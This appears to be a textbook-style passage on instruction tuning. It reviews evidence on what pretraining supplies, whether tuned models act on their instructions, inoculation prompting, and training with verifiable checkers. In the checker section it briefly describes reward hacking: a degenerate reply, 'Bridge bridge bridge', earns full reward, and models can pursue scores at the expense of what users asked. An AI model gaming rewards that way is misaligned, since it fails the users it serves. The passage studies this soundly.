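One way to test what a model can do before tuning is to put solved examples in the prompt. On 14 standard tasks, the untuned 175-billion-parameter OPT model scored 61.4% without examples, and Iyer and colleagues' tuned version scored 68.2%. With up to 32 examples, the untuned model scored 69.9% and the tuned one 70.3%, so tuning added almost no accuracy. However, GPT-3's developers had refined those prompts. On T0's more varied prompts with five examples, the tuned model still scored about seven points higher. Pretraining had evidently supplied much of the ability, but users needed a good prompt to draw on it.

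In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to make Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B follow instructions using methods that seemed unsuited to the purpose. In response tuning, they trained on 1,030 answers but replaced every instruction with an empty string. In other experiments, they kept the instructions but trained on only one kind of task, such as writing a poem from its title. Finally, they left the model's parameters unchanged and adjusted its token probabilities with three hand-written rules.

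Each model answered a broad set of user requests, and another language model chose between each answer and one from a fully instruction-tuned version of the same model. A win rate of 50% would mean the two versions were equally good.

| Adaptation | Llama-2-7B win rate (%) | OLMo-7B win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Answers without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Mathematics word problems only | 23.7 | 30.3 |
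| Poems only | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes only | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Short Python programs only | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games only | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Three hand-written rules | 24.4 | not tested |

Response tuning fell only six or seven points short of parity, although it never showed the model which answer belongs to which instruction. A simplified description of how this could work is that training makes suitable answers more probable by a factor w(y), which depends only on the answer:

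π(y | g) = π_0(y | g) × w(y) / Z(g)

Here π_0 is the pretrained model, and Z(g) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose that, after the request for a three-word summary of the bridge article, the pretrained model assigns a probability of 0.1 to continuing with a second request, 0.002 to "Council closes bridge" and 0.00002 to "Simmer until tender". If training makes both answers 200 times more probable relative to the second request, the three probabilities are in the proportions 0.1, 0.4 and 0.004. The summary is now the most likely of the three, and it is still 100 times as probable as the cooking instruction, as it was before training.

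This requires the pretrained model to rank suitable answers correctly even when it would never write them. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by comparing the probability of an instruction's own answer with that of an answer to some other instruction. Untuned Llama-2-7B gave the instruction's own answer the higher probability 80.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% untuned and 74.3% tuned. They also checked whether answers that begin by restating the question had given the instruction away, but removing these restatements barely changed OLMo's win rate.

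Surprisingly, models trained on one kind of task mostly did not carry its style over to other requests. The model trained only on poems gave a prose explanation when asked how US states got their names. The model trained on mathematics reproduced its training style when the request resembled a word problem, but for most other requests the only trace was a line at the end with four hash signs and a number. Resemblance to the training task therefore still determined how far the habits from tuning spread. The chess model was the exception, answering almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because nearly all chess games begin with one of a few moves.

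The three rules contain no information about any task. The first makes the reply more likely to end as it gets longer. The second raises or lowers the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, for instance making "I" and "We" less likely because the untuned model tended to begin refusals with them. The third makes repeated tokens less likely. At each step, Hewitt and colleagues multiplied the model's probabilities by those from the rules and rescaled the result. Removing any one rule reduced the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%. They adjusted the rules by hand on separate requests, so the rules reflect human knowledge of what good replies look like.

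These results are strong evidence that pretraining supplies much of the connection between requests and answers, but a win rate of about 24% still means losing about three times out of four to a small model tuned on about a thousand examples. Developers also increasingly add instruction data during pretraining, and Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama-2. OLMo's developers had not deliberately included any, and its results were similar, but ordinary web pages still contain questions with answers. Webson and colleagues mention sites that list trivia questions, and suggest that such pages play a large part in zero-shot generalization.

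Pretraining text can also contain test examples. A search of T5's pretraining text for passages from T0's test datasets found matches for 9% of HellaSwag's examples. Copying can't explain all of T0's success, because the search found almost no matches for the statements to be judged in ANLI, an inference dataset on which T0 also improved.

The results of response tuning seem to contradict those of FLAN, which did considerably worse when Wei and colleagues removed the instructions from its training data. Differences between the tasks probably explain this. A user's question usually makes clear what kind of reply it needs, but a model given only a film review could classify, summarize or translate it. Pretraining may therefore provide a good default for ordinary requests but not the labels and conventions of an academic dataset.

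### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The 1,030 answers in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment came from *LIMA* (2023), which proposed a strong version of the pretraining explanation. Its "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use when responding to users. *LIMA* supported this with a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. In a human study cited in *OpenScholar* (2024), people judged the model's replies equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. *LIMA* reports that the model was less robust than commercial ones, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak reply.

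The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) credits the small and diverse dataset with better generalization. Good performance with 1,000 examples doesn't establish this, because it doesn't show that more examples would have made the model worse.

More tuning examples help on many tasks. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that the performance of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on a task improved as a power of the number of tuning examples. Under a power law, each doubling of the data brings a predictable improvement, so performance keeps improving after the model has learned the format. They also found that suitable training made models much better at using new knowledge in questions that require several steps, and they call the superficial alignment hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

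*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the part of a tuned model's behaviour that it counts as superficial and added only that part to the untuned model. The resulting model's replies were safe and non-toxic, but it still did worse than the fully tuned model on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. T0 is an older example of the same limit. Its accuracy on HellaSwag was only 58% even without the instructions that had lowered its accuracy, while a version trained on HellaSwag itself reached 86%, a 28-point difference that is hard to attribute to format.

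Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it through the length of a computer program. The complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with parameters θ, is

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ on T

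A program may contain a prompt, training examples or a change to the parameters, so the definition covers different ways of adapting a model. The hypothesis is then that a pretrained model makes a short program enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit on its length. The researchers tested SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, two recent families of open models, on mathematics, translation and instruction following. For some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Models with only pretraining could also do well, but reaching their best performance typically took programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, which includes instruction tuning, programs several orders of magnitude shorter achieved the same result.

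This makes LIMA's result compatible with that of Raghavendra and colleagues, because a small amount of information can bring out a good deal of ability, although bringing out all of it takes much more. However, Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for what counts as "short". They also looked for a separate program for each task, so their measurements don't show how well one tuned model transfers to tasks left out of tuning.

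### Selecting a policy that already exists

Unlike ordinary instruction tuning, response tuning doesn't penalize a model for ignoring its instructions, because the instruction is always blank during training. Yet the tuned model's replies still depend on the instruction when users provide one. In the formula above, w(y) contains no g, so all the dependence on the goal comes from the pretrained model. Tuning selects a conditional policy that the model had already learned from text, much as Radford and colleagues' conjecture about web pages would suggest.

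The goal-conditioning reading is still compatible with this, but it has to credit pretraining with teaching many ways in which text can depend on a request, and tuning with making the helpful ones likely. The program lengths suggest that post-training also makes the goal easier to specify. A user's instruction is a very short program, and short programs seem to be enough after post-training where the pretrained model needed long ones.

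Selection also has limits. The small models that learned string rewriting had no existing policy to select, and they needed hundreds of rules before they could follow a new one. Llama-2-7B needed varied instructions for the encryption task even after pretraining. For ordinary requests, however, a model may generalize more broadly than its designer intended. A model tuned only to write recipes may also answer questions about history, medicine or anything else, so Hewitt and colleagues advise testing it as thoroughly as a general-purpose chatbot.

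### How to separate the explanations

The three explanations make different predictions about what would happen if researchers changed one part of a model's training and kept the rest fixed.

| Change | If resemblance is the cause | If variety is the cause | If pretraining is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the tuning examples most similar to the test task | Success falls | Little change | Little change |
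| Reduce the number of kinds of instruction, but keep the similar examples | Little change | Success falls | Little change |
| Remove examples of the test task from the pretraining text | Little change | Little change | Success falls |

He et al. nearly made the first change, and their model's loss got worse. Zhang et al. made a change similar to the second, but on tasks that pretraining had not covered. Training only on poems combines the first two changes, since it removes both the variety and nearly all the similar examples. The resulting models still easily beat the untuned ones, but did much worse than fully tuned models.

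The third change takes the most compute, because it means pretraining a new model on filtered text. The developer must also know what the text contains, which is harder now that pretraining increasingly includes instruction data. A substitute that needs no new pretraining would be to invent a task that no web page could contain and that is unlike anything in the tuning data. If a model tuned on many kinds of instruction could do the task from a description, and the same model tuned on one kind could not, neither resemblance to the tuning data nor pretraining alone would explain the difference. The string-rewriting models come close to this test, but every unseen rule they were tested on was the same operation with different letters.

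## Do tuned models act on what the instruction says?

A model can score well on a new task without using its instruction, because the input and the list of allowed answers may be enough to identify the task. Experiments from 2021 to 2023 found that tuned models with up to 11 billion parameters often did this. They used instructions largely to identify the allowed answers, and many misleading instructions barely lowered their scores. Larger recent models usually change their answers when the instruction changes, but small ones still tend to keep doing the familiar task.

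### When ignoring the instruction costs nothing

Instruction tuning penalizes a model for ignoring the instruction only if the input doesn't reveal the task. Suppose a training mixture has two equally common instructions, "Summarize this article in three words" and "Name the body that made the decision", and pairs both with the same articles about a city council closing a bridge. The correct answers are "Council closes bridge" and "City council", and the model chooses between them in a single step. A model that ignores the instruction can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, so its average loss is at least one bit per example, while a model that uses the instruction can bring the loss close to zero.

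A model that ignores the instruction must give the same probabilities in both cases. If it gives the summary a probability of q and the name 1 − q, its average loss is

L(q) = −½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q)

At q = 0.9 the loss is 1.20. It is lowest at q = ½, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A model that uses the instruction can give the right answer a probability of 1 every time and reach a loss of zero, so training favors using the instruction.

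Now suppose that the summary instruction appears only with news articles, and that the other instruction is "Name the main ingredient" and appears only with recipes. A model can distinguish recipes from news articles, so it can reach zero loss without using the instruction. A model that does use the instruction also reaches zero, so the training loss doesn't show which model we have. The two differ only on new kinds of requests. If a user asks for a three-word summary of a recipe for stuffed zucchini, for example, the model that ignores instructions will answer "Zucchini".

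Real mixtures lie between these extremes. If a share s of the examples has inputs that both instructions use, and the other inputs give the task away, the lowest loss without the instruction is s × ln 2. With s at 10%, that is only 0.07 nats. In general, the most that a model can gain from the instruction is

I(G; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | G, X)

where H(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that a model can reach from the input alone, and H(Y | G, X) is the lowest it can reach from the instruction and input together. The difference is called the conditional mutual information between instruction and answer. Academic datasets probably keep it low, since a pair of sentences to compare looks quite different from a film review or a passage with a question.

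In *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found something close to the recipe case in models that classify items in a network, such as research papers linked by citations. One of these models, LLaGA, had learned each task from a single fixed instruction. When the researchers asked it for the least probable category, it repeated the correct category for about 97% of the papers it had previously classified correctly. When they replaced the instruction with a sentence about ducks planning a concert in the park, followed by the usual list of categories, LLaGA still named a category about 97% of the time.

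More training on varied instructions helped only with the kinds of variation it contained. The researchers tuned LLaGA further on reworded instructions and on instructions with new category names. Its accuracy with new names rose from 16% to 90%, averaged over three datasets. But it still almost never changed its answer when asked for the least probable category, and it now named a category every time in response to the prompt about ducks.

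### The Task-Specificity Score

Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, estimate how much an instruction matters for a single training example. A language model reads the input x and proposes K other instructions, g_1 to g_K, that a user might plausibly give with it. It doesn't see the answer y. A frozen pretrained model then compares the answer's probability under its own instruction g with its average probability under the alternatives:

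TSS(g, x, y) = ln [ p_θ(y | g, x) / ((1/K) Σ_k p_θ(y | g_k, x)) ]

If "Council closes bridge" has a probability of 0.2 under its own instruction and averages 0.02 under four alternatives, the score is ln 10, or 2.3. A score near zero means the answer is about as likely under the alternatives. This happens, for example, when the same sentence could answer a question about a passage or summarize it.

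Kadasi and colleagues present the score as an approximation to the conditional mutual information above. In the toy mixture with shared articles, a perfect model gives each answer a probability of 1 under its own instruction and ½ on average over both instructions. The log of the ratio is therefore ln 2, the same 0.69 nats as before.

In the recipe mixture, an example can get a high score even if the trained model ignores the instruction. "Zucchini" scores high because it is likely under "Name the main ingredient" and unlikely under most other requests about a recipe. But the model can ignore the instruction because no recipe in the mixture ever comes with a different one. The score measures whether the answer fits its instruction better than it fits other instructions somebody might have written, even if they are not in the training data. To force the model to use the instruction, a designer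 would have to add those other instructions to the mixture, each with its own answer.

Selecting training data by the score brought small gains. Kadasi and colleagues tuned three models with about a billion parameters or fewer on three instruction datasets, keeping only 5% of the examples. In eight of the nine combinations, some version of the score beat a random selection of the same size. The best method gained an average of 0.7 points on the sum of four test scores, or less than 0.2 points per test. Picking the best of several methods after seeing the results also inflates this figure. The four tests measure knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, so they are weak evidence of whether the selected examples taught the models to use their instructions.

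### Misleading prompts

A direct way to test whether a model uses an instruction is to give it a wrong one. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, did this with natural language inference, which T0's designers had left out of its training. (Webson also worked on T0.) They wrote more than 30 templates that placed different text around the same two sentences:

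- proper instructions, such as asking whether the first sentence justifies the second
- moderately misleading ones, such as asking whether the second sentence paraphrases the first
- extremely misleading ones, such as asking whether the text is sports news
- irrelevant remarks, such as a cooking tip about fish flakes
- no text apart from the two sentences

A model that obeyed the misleading instructions would do badly. In a sample of 30 sentence pairs, the second sentence followed from the first in 17 but paraphrased it in only one.

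When given no examples, the three-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with moderately or extremely misleading instructions as with proper ones. The 11-billion-parameter version did worse when the instructions were extremely misleading or irrelevant, but not when they were moderately misleading. Only T0++, which is the same size but was trained on more datasets, did significantly better with proper instructions than with every other category.

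Even T0++ sometimes failed to do what the template asked. It reached 78% accuracy when the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper instruction. Nearly all the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would have scored about 53%. Accuracy was still 72% when the template instead contained a remark about how annoying English inflections are.

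Webson and Pavlick also trained several models on between 4 and 256 labelled examples with each template. The models learned about as fast with irrelevant text as with proper instructions. The choice of answer words mattered far more. With 32 examples, ALBERT, a small model, had a median accuracy 22 points higher when "yes" meant that the second sentence followed from the first than when "no" meant this. T0 also learned faster from an irrelevant question answered with "yes" or "no" than from a proper instruction answered with "cat" or "dog".

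Removing all the template text made the models much less accurate, so these results don't show that they ignored the template altogether. More likely, two sentences and a choice between "yes" and "no" suggested a default task, which T0 performed unless the template was very different. That would resemble the recipe mixture, with the sentence pair in place of the recipe. But accuracy can't settle how a model interprets a prompt. Webson and Pavlick point out that even a person who understood instructions perfectly might score the same with a good instruction as with a bad one, if the task was too hard or they chose to disregard the instruction.

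### Stripped task definitions

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, changed the instructions in both training and testing. They used Super-NaturalInstructions and a T5 model with 770 million parameters. For classification tasks, they cut each task definition down to the list of allowed answers, and for writing tasks, they removed the definition completely. These models did almost as well as models trained and tested with the full definitions.

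Training on one example per task raised accuracy on unfamiliar classification tasks from 13% to 43%, but picking an allowed answer at random scored 42.6%. The training also raised the share of responses that were allowed answers from 27% to 97%. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy therefore came from learning what an answer should look like. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so further training did teach the model something about choosing between the answers.

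The same comparison helps to explain T0's poor result on Super-NaturalInstructions. Kung and Peng found that only 65% of T0's answers to classification tasks were among the allowed ones, and it scored below random guessing. When they restricted it to the allowed answers, its accuracy rose from 34% to 51%, slightly above that of a small Tk-Instruct model under the same restriction. T0 often failed to produce the expected words, which is a different problem from failing to work out the task. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), which examines how models represent instructions internally, separately measures whether an answer is of a valid type for the instruction and whether it is correct.

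In Kung and Peng's main experiment, the prompts still contained two solved examples, so a model given no definition could work out many tasks from the examples. Their results therefore show that the definitions added little to the examples, but not what a model does with a definition alone.

Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, tested which parts of a task definition matter. They labelled the content of every definition in the English part of Super-NaturalInstructions, removed one kind of content at a time, and retrained the models. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on 76 held-out tasks. Every prompt included two solved examples.

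| Definition in the prompt | T5, 770 million | T5, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 47.6 | 53.6 |
| None | 43.6 | 44.3 |
| Full, but with the words in random order | 45.3 | 48.6 |
| Short form with category, domain, reasoning type and allowed answers | 46.8 | 53.2 |
| Full, without the description of the input | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Full, without the allowed answers and their meanings | 43.6 | 43.9 |

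Removing the allowed answers and their meanings hurt performance as much as removing the whole definition, while removing the description of the input made little difference. This fits the toy case, because the model already sees the input, so describing it adds nothing new.

Yin and colleagues correctly conclude that the models rely on only part of the definition, but that part often states the task. For example, one definition tells the model to answer "Text one" if the first sentence is simpler. When a task used answers that had appeared in training, such as "yes" and "no", removing the explanation of what each answer meant lowered classification scores by 13 points, while removing the list of allowed answers did not lower them. If the models had used the definition only to learn the form of the answer, removing those explanations wouldn't have lowered the scores.

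The larger model also gained more from the definition, 9.4 points compared with 4.0. This suggests that Kung and Peng's result partly reflects the size of their main model. Size can't be the whole explanation, because when they repeated the experiment with LLaMA-7B, cutting down the definitions still lowered the score by only about three points. They also tested Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned on varied requests, without training it on Super-NaturalInstructions. Its score on writing tasks dropped from 44.4 to 34.8 with the reduced prompts. Training on varied requests may have made it depend more on the definition, but the reduced prompts were also new to it, whereas the other models had trained on them.

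### Evidence that models use the description

FLAN did worse on held-out task types when its training examples had no instructions, which suggests that its gains did not come simply from training on many tasks. It also did substantially worse when each training input began with a short label naming the task and dataset, such as "Translation: WMT'14 to French", instead of an instruction.

The version without instructions is the weaker evidence, because the FLAN team had to test it with instructions, which it had never seen. They tested the labelled version with both labels and instructions, and it fell short either way. A label can identify a familiar task, but the label of an unfamiliar dataset may give the model little idea of what to write. A sentence has an advantage as a goal because it can describe a new task in familiar words.

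Super-NaturalInstructions reports a more detailed comparison using a three-billion-parameter T5 model. The team trained versions of the model with different kinds of prompt and tested each version on every kind. The label in the table is a short string combining the dataset's name and the task category, and the scores are ROUGE-L on the 119 English test tasks.

| Training prompt | Tested with label | Tested with definition | Tested with two examples | Tested with definition and examples |
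|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 21.2 | 33.3 | 23.0 | 33.7 |
| Definition | 17.3 | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples | 12.7 | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Definition and examples | 12.4 | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

Without solved examples in the prompt, the model scored 45.0 when it was trained and tested with definitions, more than twice its score with labels. Kung and Peng did not test this case, since their prompts kept the examples. Definitions list the allowed answers, so some of the advantage may come from showing the model what form its answer should take. But definitions still added five points when the prompt already had two examples, which also show that form.

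Even after training on hundreds of tasks, the version trained only on examples scored 22.4 when it received only a definition, half the score of the version trained on definitions. The definition-trained version was also much weaker with examples alone. The version trained on both handled either one well. The model therefore needed training on both descriptions and demonstrations of goals, so the designer has to decide how users will express their goals, as well as which goals to include.

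### Instructions that override a familiar task

In more recent tests, a model must do a familiar task in an unfamiliar way, so that following the instruction and following a habit lead to different answers. *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (2023), an early example, changed the answer words in nine classification datasets. Larger tuned models generally did better when the words were natural or neutral. When the words were used against their usual meaning, results differed sharply between model families, and even within a family depending on which words were used.

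Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested five Qwen3.5 models that share a design and a training recipe. They asked the models to choose an incorrect option in multiple-choice questions, to give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They then took the questions each model answered correctly under the ordinary instruction and measured how often it repeated that answer when told to do otherwise. The table shows this failure rate in percent for one dataset of each kind, averaged over three wordings of the instruction.

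| Parameters | Choose a wrong option (ARC-Challenge) | Give the opposite sentiment (Rotten Tomatoes) | Double the answer (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 79.8 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 92.1 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 36.1 | 36.8 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 20.1 | 49.9 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 | 17.7 |

The smallest models could classify reviews quite well, but they nearly always gave the true sentiment when asked for the opposite. The largest model almost always avoided the correct option when told to. Since these models were trained with the same recipe, size explains most of the difference. The behavior that Webson and Pavlick found in 2021 persists in small models trained with recent methods.

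Several details make the middle of the table hard to interpret. A model choosing at random would repeat the correct answer 25% of the time with four options and 50% of the time with two sentiments, so some of these rates are close to chance. The rates also depend heavily on wording. The 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate on Rotten Tomatoes had a standard deviation of 37 points across the three wordings, so it followed some and not others. The smallest model solved only about 16 of the 180 MultiArith problems to begin with. The arithmetic rates count a failure only when the model repeats the original answer, so they do not count a wrong attempt at doubling as a failure.

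Farajidizaji and Raina also turned off the models' reasoning mode and, for the first two tasks, compared the probabilities of the allowed answers at the first token of the reply. A model therefore had to find the right answer and reverse it without writing anything down. Some models may have failed because doing both at once is hard, rather than because they overlooked the instruction, but the 27-billion-parameter model did both on most questions under the same conditions.

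*KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) had found larger failures in much bigger models. The models had to answer multiple-choice questions from five datasets and make a small change to the answer, such as printing it in capitals, writing a number in words, or adding one to it. The next table shows each model's accuracy when it only had to give the letter of the right option, and its average drop in accuracy on the modified tasks.

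| Model | Accuracy with option letter | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 36% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 55% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 81% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 83% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 36.2% |

Some instructions didn't apply to the question, such as adding one to an answer that isn't a number. The model should then have printed the answer unchanged, but these instructions still lowered accuracy by 5 to 30%. No change was needed, so difficulty can hardly explain the drop. Other losses are weaker evidence about whether the model used the instruction. Reversing a phrase or alternating capitals requires working with single letters, which language models can access only indirectly because a token usually contains several. An answer with one wrong letter also scored zero, even though the model had plainly tried to follow the instruction.

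GPT-4o dates from 2024, and far more capable models have since replaced it, so these figures do not describe the best current models. The method still applies. A score on a familiar task is weak evidence of instruction-following unless the model is also tested on the same inputs with an instruction that calls for a different answer. That condition also created the penalty in the toy case.

### Rewording the instruction

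A model that uses the meaning of an instruction should also give the same answer when only the wording changes. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested this by giving Qwen3 models ten wordings of the same instruction to judge whether a passage answers a search query. For each wording, Choi scored the model's passage rankings from 0 to 1, then used the standard deviation of the ten scores to measure sensitivity to wording. The smallest model's scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.48.

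Choi then fine-tuned each model on this task alone with one fixed instruction, either a short one or a longer one that defined relevance in detail. None of the ten test instructions appeared in training.

| Parameters | Sensitivity before | After training with short instruction | After training with detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| 4 billion | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
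| 8 billion | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Larger models were steadier before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning made the two smaller models much steadier. For the largest model, neither training instruction had a statistically reliable effect by itself, but the difference between their effects was reliable. Gemma-2-9B showed a similar but uncertain difference, and Mistral-7B did not. The results also depended on the scoring method. On a set of shopping queries, the 8-billion-parameter model seemed to become more sensitive after fine-tuning when it wrote its answers freely, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two allowed answers.

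Lower sensitivity to wording is useful in a search engine, but it isn't evidence that a model uses its instruction. Training with one fixed instruction is the extreme version of the recipe mixture, because the instruction never helps to predict the answer and the model can ignore it. A model that did so would perform the same with all ten wordings. LLaGA behaved roughly like this. Rewording its instructions lowered its accuracy by only about three points, and reversing them hardly changed its answers. Choi did not test reversed instructions, so we can't tell from the results whether the fine-tuned models understood the new wordings or had stopped depending on them. To find out, the same model would have to be tested both on changes to the instruction that should leave the answer the same and on changes that should alter it.

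### Inoculation prompting

Further evidence comes from training a model on behaviour that the designer does not want. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on Spanish replies written in capital letters, adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training. When they tested the model without that instruction, it replied in English but still in capitals. The same method reduced the general misbehaviour that can follow from fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

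They favour the explanation that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training has less to change. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the score of a target token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If the instruction raises a Spanish word's probability from 0.01 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1. The instruction doesn't make capital letters more likely, so the model still fully learns to use them.

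This supports the goal-conditioning reading more directly than a high test score does. Spanish and capitals appeared in the same training examples, under the same instruction. If the model had treated the instruction as a meaningless marker, it would have had no basis for linking it to one trait and not the other. The model must have already associated the instruction's words with writing in Spanish, and that association determined what it learned from the new data.

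The method fails where the model has no such association to draw on. In another 2025 paper on inoculation prompting, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues found that instructions that drew out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training also suppressed it better afterwards. An instruction the model can't yet follow should therefore give little protection. The designer also has to notice the trait in the data and describe it, which is difficult for a subtle bias. Because inoculation ties the trait to an instruction without removing it, a user who gives that instruction, or a similar one, may bring the trait back.

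## What changes when instructions come with checkers instead of written answers?

A checker is a program or grading rule that decides whether a reply satisfies its instruction. Training with checkers gives each instruction a separate test of success, which written answers do not provide. The model writes its own replies, and a program counts the words, runs the code or compares the final number with a known answer. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Lambert describes it as the newest kind of post-training. It makes models better at following exact instructions, including some kinds they did not train on, but a model can also learn to pursue a high score at the expense of what the user asked for.

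### How a checker scores a reply

Suppose the request about the bridge article is now "Summarize this article in three words and include the word 'bridge'." One checker counts the words and another searches for "bridge". Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models on requests like this with the reward

R(g, x, y) = Σ_i v_i × m_i × w_i

where v_i is the result of the i-th checker, and m_i and w_i are a multiplier and a weight that the designer sets. The table shows four replies a model might write, with each checker worth one point.

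| Reply | Three words | Contains "bridge" | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council closes bridge | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| The council will close the bridge Monday | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Bridge bridge bridge | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Mayor wins election | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The last column comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm Pyatkin and colleagues used with 16 replies to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Training makes the first and third replies more probable and the other two less probable. "Bridge bridge bridge" gets the same reward as the real summary because neither checker tests whether the reply summarizes anything.

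If the user asks for seven words instead, the word counter gives the second reply 1 and the other three 0. The replies are the same, but their scores change with the goal. The success test in *Hindsight Experience Replay* worked the same way, whereas InstructGPT's learned reward could only rank replies to the same request.

Imitating a written answer gives the model much less information about the goal than training with a checker, because the answer doesn't show which other replies would pass or fail. Training with a checker rewards any reply that passes and penalizes the model's replies that fail, as long as some of the 16 replies do better than others.

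For a programming request, the checkers are usually unit tests, which run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A request such as "Write a persuasive letter asking the council to keep the bridge open" can't be tested this way, so designers write a rubric, a list of criteria for that one request. The criteria might be that the letter names the bridge, describes a drawback of closing it and asks for a specific decision. A second language model judges each criterion, which is why Lambert calls rubrics prompt-specific AI feedback. InfoBench, one of the tests that Zhang and colleagues used in *Replay Failures as Successes*, breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 questions of this sort. A letter could meet all three criteria and still not be persuasive.

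### IFEval and IFBench

IFEval (Zhou et al., 2023) is the best-known test of whether models follow instructions that a program can check. Its 541 prompts draw on 25 types of constraint, such as word limits, required keywords and output formats. By 2025, many models scored above 80% on it, including some with only two billion parameters. But developers had also built training data from the same 25 types, so a high score could reflect practice on those types rather than a general ability to follow instructions precisely.

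Pyatkin and colleagues made a second test, IFBench, by writing 58 new types of constraint and attaching them to 300 prompts from real conversations. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. In results from July 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. IFBench is still in use, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) calls it the newer and more challenging of the two tests.

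Pyatkin and colleagues interpret the gap between the two scores as overfitting to IFEval. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap, but they also chose the new constraints to be difficult, so the gap reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty. Another of their experiments isolates unfamiliarity better. They trained models on IFEval's own constraints but changed the numbers between training and testing, for example by setting limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in testing. These models consistently scored lower than models trained on the same range as the test. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as the models trained on the test range, and often better.

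For training, the team wrote 29 types of constraint that are not in IFBench and combined them with IFEval's 25. They attached as many as six constraints to each ordinary request and kept a list of pairs that contradict each other. The table shows the results for two models. Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, had already gone through supervised and preference training, while Qwen2.5 had only been pretrained. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge replies to general requests.

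| Model and training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Tülu 3, checkers | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Tülu 3, checkers and a preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, checkers | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 |

Tülu 3 gained 19 points on constraints that were absent from its training, which is good evidence of transfer. In terms of the four-room grid, however, most of these constraints are like untrained cells in rooms where other cells were trained. Pyatkin and colleagues designed the training constraints to exercise copying, counting and formatting, and IFBench tests the same skills. When they left whole categories of constraint out of training, IFEval scores fell most without length or keyword constraints and hardly changed without capitalization or format constraints.

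Models also did better when trained on up to five or six constraints per request rather than up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. Adding IFEval's easier, familiar constraints to the 29 new ones raised IFEval scores but affected IFBench much less.

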